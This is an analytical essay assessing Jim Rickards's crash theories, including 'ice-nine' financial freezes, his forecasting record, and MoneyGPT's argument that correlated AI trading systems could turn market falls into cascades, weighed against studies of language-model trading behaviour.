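Rickards predicts that in the next crash, governments will freeze the financial system because they won't be able to rescue it. He calls this "ice-nine", after a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that turns any water it touches to ice. He argues that a partial freeze only moves the panic. If regulators block bank deposits, people will pull their money out of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many savers treat like bank accounts. If regulators block those too, people will sell bonds, so he concludes that the freeze has to cover everything.

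Rickards has precedents for ice-nine. During the crisis in Cyprus, which he dates to 2012 but which peaked in March 2013, the authorities closed the banks and turned 47.5 percent of uninsured deposits at the Bank of Cyprus into shares. Greece restricted withdrawals in 2015. In 2014 American regulators allowed money market funds to suspend withdrawals, and the G20 group of large economies backed plans to make banks' creditors absorb losses. Rickards takes "creditors" to mean depositors, but the plan he quotes applies only to uninsured ones. He also counts extra capital requirements for the largest American banks as part of ice-nine, because a bank that falls short can't pay dividends. He had asked for higher capital requirements himself in 2009.

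Cyprus and Greece are poor guides to what the United States would do, because they used the euro and couldn't create it on their own, whereas the Federal Reserve can create dollars. Rickards told Mises Wire that the Fed had "no dry powder" because it had never reversed the purchases it made after 2008. He expected the International Monetary Fund to step in by issuing its own reserve asset, the special drawing right, while savers waited months for their money.

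In the panic of March 2020, the Fed did the opposite of what Rickards had predicted. It expanded its balance sheet from about $4.2 trillion to more than $7 trillion in three months, and banks and exchanges stayed open. The IMF did issue $650 billion in special drawing rights, but not until August 2021. Rickards was right about how people react to a freeze, but American regulators drew the opposite conclusion from it. They abolished the money market rule in 2023, partly because the threat of a freeze had encouraged investors to get out early.

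### His record of forecasts

Rickards says nobody can predict the date of a crash. He told Congress that power curves, like the Richter scale, have "low predictive value" but still show how strong to make the buildings. In *The Road to Ruin* he compares panics to hurricanes in Miami. Forecasters can't say years ahead what day one will hit, but they can estimate how often hurricanes come and how strong they will be.

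But Rickards has only a handful of crises to work from, while seismologists have records of many thousands of earthquakes. In the book he lists panics in 1987, 1994, 1998 and 2008, an average of seven years apart. If crises arrived at random at that rate, there would be a 76 percent chance of at least one in any ten years, so a forecaster with no theory could warn of another crisis within a decade and usually be right.

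Rickards still named a year, 2018. One chapter of the book is titled "Earthquake: 2018", though it ends by calling a collapse likely but not inevitable. In The Investor's Podcast's *TIP113* (2016), he said 2018 was "not a hard and fast prediction" but a "reasonable estimate", which he reached by adding ten years to 2008. He was less careful with Mises Wire, where he called 2018 "my forecast" and the next crisis "definitely imminent". Penguin's summary of *The Road to Ruin* also says the next crisis is coming "soon". American stocks fell by almost 20 percent in late 2018 and then recovered, without a financial panic.

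Rickards also claims that Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence comes in, lets him draw conclusions from very little data. His main example is a secret deal to weaken the dollar that he believes the United States, China, Japan and the euro area made in Shanghai in February 2016. He lists ten later statements and decisions that fit the deal, compares them to ten coin tosses that all came up heads, and puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 1,000. But he chose the ten events himself, and in several of them officials at or around a summit simply praised cooperation, which they would probably have done anyway. Bayes' theorem requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be without a deal, and treating each event as a coin toss gives a bad estimate.

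Rickards has been less accurate about how severe crises would be than about when they would happen. In 2009 he expected the crisis to produce results as severe as the Great Depression. US unemployment peaked at 10 percent that October, compared with about 25 percent in 1933. In *The Road to Ruin* he listed deadly epidemics as a possible trigger of the next panic and warned that heavily indebted societies don't recover from such disasters. An epidemic did set off the next panic, in 2020. US stocks fell by a third in five weeks but were back at a record high by August.

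## How MoneyGPT applies the theory to AI trading

In *MoneyGPT*, Rickards worries less about the size of the financial system than about how its traders make decisions. He expects banks and funds to hand more and more of those decisions to similar AI systems. He thinks these systems will turn a market fall into a collapse without malfunctioning, because each will do what its owner wants and get out early.

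### How one sensible sale becomes a crash

Rickards's argument starts from the fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that what works for one person works when everyone does it. In the Financial Sense interview *Jim Rickards on MoneyGPT* (2024), he gives the example of a football fan who stands up to see better. The people behind him stand up too, and soon everyone in the stadium is standing and nobody has a better view.

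Similarly, a manager who sells early in a crash, waits in cash and buys back near the bottom does well. But Rickards argues that many AI systems learn this rule from similar data, so when prices fall, each system's sale pushes them low enough to trigger the next. He expects bank runs to be just as fast, and Marr (2024), in *AI And The Global Economy*, quotes him on Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in two days in 2023.

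Rickards says nobody will step in to buy. A human trader might decide that the market has fallen far enough, but Rickards calls this common sense "almost non-programmable". The New York Stock Exchange also no longer has specialists, dealers who had the exclusive right to make a market in a share and a duty to buy when everyone else was selling.

This is the weakest step in the argument. "Buy when the market is down 20 percent" takes one line of code, and many funds already follow a similar rule. Suppose a fund keeps 60 percent of its money in stocks and 40 percent in bonds. If it starts with $100 and stocks fall by 20 percent, it has $48 in stocks and $40 in bonds, so it has to buy $4.80 of stocks to get back to 60 percent. In 2025, the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira simulated a market and found that language models would trade as value investors, trend followers or market makers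 if he told them to. Specialists weren't much of a safeguard either, since they were working on 19 October 1987 and the market still crashed.

Rickards writes that circuit breakers, which halt trading after prices fall by a set percentage, "offer a time-out but not more". American exchanges stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 is down 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and they close for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020 the index hit the first limit on four days but never reached the second. On 16 March it kept falling after the pause and closed down 12 percent, which supports Rickards's view.

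### The panic in chapter one

MoneyGPT is nonfiction, but its first chapter describes an imagined crash. Hedge fund traders in Mallorca bet that the market will fall, then release a deepfake video of a speech the Federal Reserve chairman never gave. A false press release on the Fed's hacked website seems to confirm it, and news channels repeat it before anyone checks. Trading systems that read the headlines sell within milliseconds. Meanwhile, a Chinese cyber unit that has been waiting for a bad day in the markets, when its attack will do more damage, breaks into a large broker's order system and adds its own sell orders. One character, Nick, learns from Sarah, his AI trading system, that regulators have closed his bank and that he has only his gold left. Rickards advises people to keep 10 percent of their wealth in gold.

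Rickards stresses that there is "no mastermind", since none of these groups knows what the others are doing. This is his old argument that what matters in an avalanche is the slope, not the snowflake that sets it off. But a faked speech, a hacked central bank and a hacked broker on the same day are together a very large trigger. The story is a plausible account of how attackers could crash a market, but it gives no reason to think that a small trigger would be enough.

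### What portfolio insurers did in 1987

Rickards calls the 1987 crash a foretaste of AI trading, but he gets the mechanism wrong. In his account, providers of portfolio insurance had to buy put options as the market fell. The sellers of the puts then shorted stocks to protect themselves, which pushed the market down further and forced the insurers to buy more puts.

Portfolio insurance was a way to get the protection of a put option without buying one. Managers used a formula to decide how much to sell as prices fell. Most sold stock index futures, contracts to trade the whole index at a later date, because these were quicker and cheaper to sell than hundreds of separate shares. Their selling pushed futures below the value of the shares in the index. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which pushed prices down on the stock exchange too.

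Kohli (2026) writes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that the money managed under such formulas totalled $60 billion to $90 billion. Nicholas Brady's presidential task force on the crash found that portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and a little under $2 billion of shares on 19 October.

The correction makes Rickards's comparison stronger. The economist Sanford Grossman pointed out in 1988 that heavy demand for real put options would have pushed up their price, showing everyone how much selling lay ahead. The formulas produced no such price signal. Selling rules inside AI systems would be just as hard to see from outside, and so were the copied positions that sank LTCM.

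### When a fall spreads and when it stops

Suppose ten funds of equal size each sell everything once the market has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. The table shows the total fall after all the selling ends.

| Triggers of the ten funds | Initial fall of 2% | Initial fall of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 4% … 11% | 12% | 15% |
| 2%, 4%, 6% … 20% | 3% | 9% |
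| All at 5% | 2% | 15% |

In the top row, a 2 percent fall makes the first fund sell. That sale deepens the fall to 3 percent, which makes the second fund sell, and so on through all ten. When the triggers are two points apart, the first sale still deepens the fall to 3 percent, but this is short of the next trigger, so the selling stops. When all the triggers are at 5 percent, a 2 percent fall causes no sales, but a 5 percent fall makes all ten funds sell at once.

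Making the funds identical therefore makes the outcome all or nothing, which isn't always worse. For a small shock, the most dangerous arrangement is one where the triggers are close together but not the same. Sharp (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers Of AI In Finance*, quotes Rickards as saying that AI systems have various trigger points and that "all will be triggered eventually", which is true of the top row but not of the one below it. By October 2026 he was saying instead that the limits are the same.

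The gap between triggers also determines R, the number of further sales that each sale causes. If a sale lowers the price by one point, R is 1 when the triggers are one point apart and about 0.5 when they are two points apart. If every fund doubled in size and no buyers were added, each sale would lower the price by two points. The funds with triggers two points apart would then all sell, and a 2 percent fall would end at 22 percent. The size that matters here is the amount of money that sells by rule relative to the amount ready to buy, not the size of the financial system.

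If an eleventh fund buys when the fall reaches 6 percent, before the next fund sells, the 12 percent crash in the top row ends at 5 percent. A circuit breaker makes no difference in this example, because the funds still have the same triggers when trading restarts. Rickards is right that a pause helps only if it attracts buyers or gives managers time to switch the rule off.

### What is left of the older theory

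MoneyGPT takes the cascade and the unimportant trigger from Rickards's earlier work. It adds the loss of diversity among traders, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier test for a complex system. That test requires participants who differ from one another, so a market of identical robots would not qualify as a complex system.

The introduction to *MoneyGPT* describes "recursive trading", in which selling causes more selling, but doesn't mention complexity theory, so connecting the two is an inference, though an easy one. A press release for the book, distributed by GlobeNewswire (2025), warns of a "curse of scale", meaning that AI traders crowd into the same trades. This could happen in a financial system of any size.

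The press release also named 11 April 2025 as a critical date for an "AI Doom Loop", in which the market would fall 20 percent in two hours and then another 20 percent. American stocks did crash that month, but a week earlier and because of new tariffs. The S&P 500 lost more than 10 percent over 3 and 4 April. On 11 April it rose by almost 2 percent.

### Do AI traders behave alike?

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four language models a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played for an earlier study. An asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the crowd is herding.

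In the two main versions of the game, the models followed their hints in 61 and 97 percent of decisions, and the professionals in 46 and 51 percent. The professionals herded about 5 or 6 percent of the time, and the models never did. In the first version the models traded against the crowd in about 9 percent of decisions, so Rickards is wrong that there are no contrarians among the robots.

This wasn't because the models were wise. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Given those trades, the asset's expected value was at least 83, even for a trader with a bad hint. But one model, Claude 3.7, worked out the value from the hint alone and chose to sell if the hint was bad. When the researchers told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, according to Hansen and Lee (2026), an update of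 the same work. A fund would want its AI to maximize profit, so the higher figure may be the better guide.

Each trader in the game also receives a separate hint. Traders who ignore the crowd make a market steadier only if they have different information from one another, and Rickards complains that AI systems all read the same news. Hansen and Lee left that problem for others to study.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, took it up. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and set aside the part of each decision that simply responded to a gap between the price and the true value. What remained tended to move together, and more so among the more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If σ² is the variance of this remainder for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models,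 the variance of the average of N models is:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the first term at 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.5. Even a huge number of models would therefore remove only about half the variance. The models overlap a great deal but are not identical, since identical robots would have a ρ of 1.

Next, Ross and colleagues simulated a market of AI traders and traders who bought and sold at random. Adding AI traders normally made prices more accurate, because they bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high. But adding them made prices less accurate when they all read the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the market contained only AI traders, this commentary raised the average pricing error to five to seven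 times the baseline.

That is the best evidence for the deepfake scenario in Rickards's first chapter. But the commentary was unanimous, included an instruction to trade on the lower value, and was never corrected. In a real panic, the Fed would probably deny the speech quickly, though perhaps not before a lot of selling.

Smaller pieces of evidence are mixed on how alike AI traders are. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that AI traders end up with more similar portfolios than people do. In another simulated market, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders disagree enough for trading volume to rise and fall with their disagreement. AI traders could fairly be described as more alike than people, but not as identical.

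### Shared models or shared selling rules

Regulators take the general risk seriously. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, warned in 2024 that wide use of AI could make markets more correlated. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms using similar models might take similar positions and worsen a shock by reacting in the same way.

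The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann give a more precise version. When a shock hits, each AI system has to predict whether the others will hold or sell. If they all predict that the others will hold, they can stop prices from falling faster than people could. If they predict that the others will sell, each has to sell before the others, and a crisis that used to take days might take minutes. The result is all-or-nothing, as with the ten funds.

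Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that adding more AI agents cannot diversify away a fault in a model they all share. They want dependence on any single model to be limited before trouble starts. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting them to real markets to later work.

Kohli disagrees about the remedy. He simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients, using 33 years of American stock returns. Spreading the clients across more AI providers barely changed market-wide selling in the worst periods. Agents that shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. Automatic risk rules, such as halving a client's holdings after a 15 percent loss, caused the damage. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10 percent of the market made the fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper.

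If Kohli is right, Rickards should worry more about shared stop-loss limits, which make a system sell after a set loss, than about shared AI models. But Kohli wrote the risk rules into his simulation, so it can't show how many real managers use them.

Nobody seems to know how much money AI systems already control. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Rickards says that AI "is now making most of the decisions" and that more than 95 percent of trading on the New York Stock Exchange is automated. But software that carries out an order is different from software that decides to sell. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 percent used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22 percent used them to help with portfolio decisions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the field still lacks studies of the combined effect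 of many AI agents on a market at scale.

### Tapping the brakes

Rickards compares a crash to driving on ice, where a driver should tap the brakes rather than slam them. After a fall of a certain size, the exchange would carry out only half of each sell order and put the rest in a queue. If the market kept falling, it would carry out only a tenth.

Kohli's simulation gives this some support. In it, spreading out the risk limits, selling more slowly, and capping the agents' share of trading together cut the selling in the worst periods by 63 percent. Slower selling worked best against rules that trigger selling after a loss, because it gave buyers time to arrive, while spreading out the limits worked best against rules that trigger selling when prices become more volatile.

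Traders could get around the plan by inflating their orders. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares, and knows that the exchange will carry out half the order, can ask to sell 2,000. Traders would also try to sell before the limit took effect, as investors did when money market funds threatened to freeze withdrawals. An exchange could prevent inflated orders by checking what each seller owns, but it would be hard to stop people from selling early.

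### What Rickards said in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Rickards was warning about AI in markets while dismissing larger fears about it. In September, Rickards (2026) argued in *The Real AI Threat* that superintelligence is impossible because nobody can program "abductive logic", by which he means gut feeling or common sense. He gives the same reason for thinking that computers won't buy in a crash. He also suggested that warnings of an AI apocalypse might be a "psyop" to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

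In October, Rickards (2026) made the strongest version of his market argument in *When the Robots All Sell*. He said that trading systems mostly use the same factors, stop-loss limits and news, and he called AI "the ultimate resonator". He also cited a "Law of Conservation of Information" from his collaborator Bill Dembski, under which AI can rearrange existing information but "cannot find new information".

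Evidence against that claim appeared within a month. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rickards could reply that the proof was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics, but that is also true of every proof a human finds.

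His market argument requires AI systems to sell at the same time under stress. They could do that however intelligent they were, so the argument doesn't depend on the claim. In the tests by Ross and colleagues, the more capable models behaved most alike.
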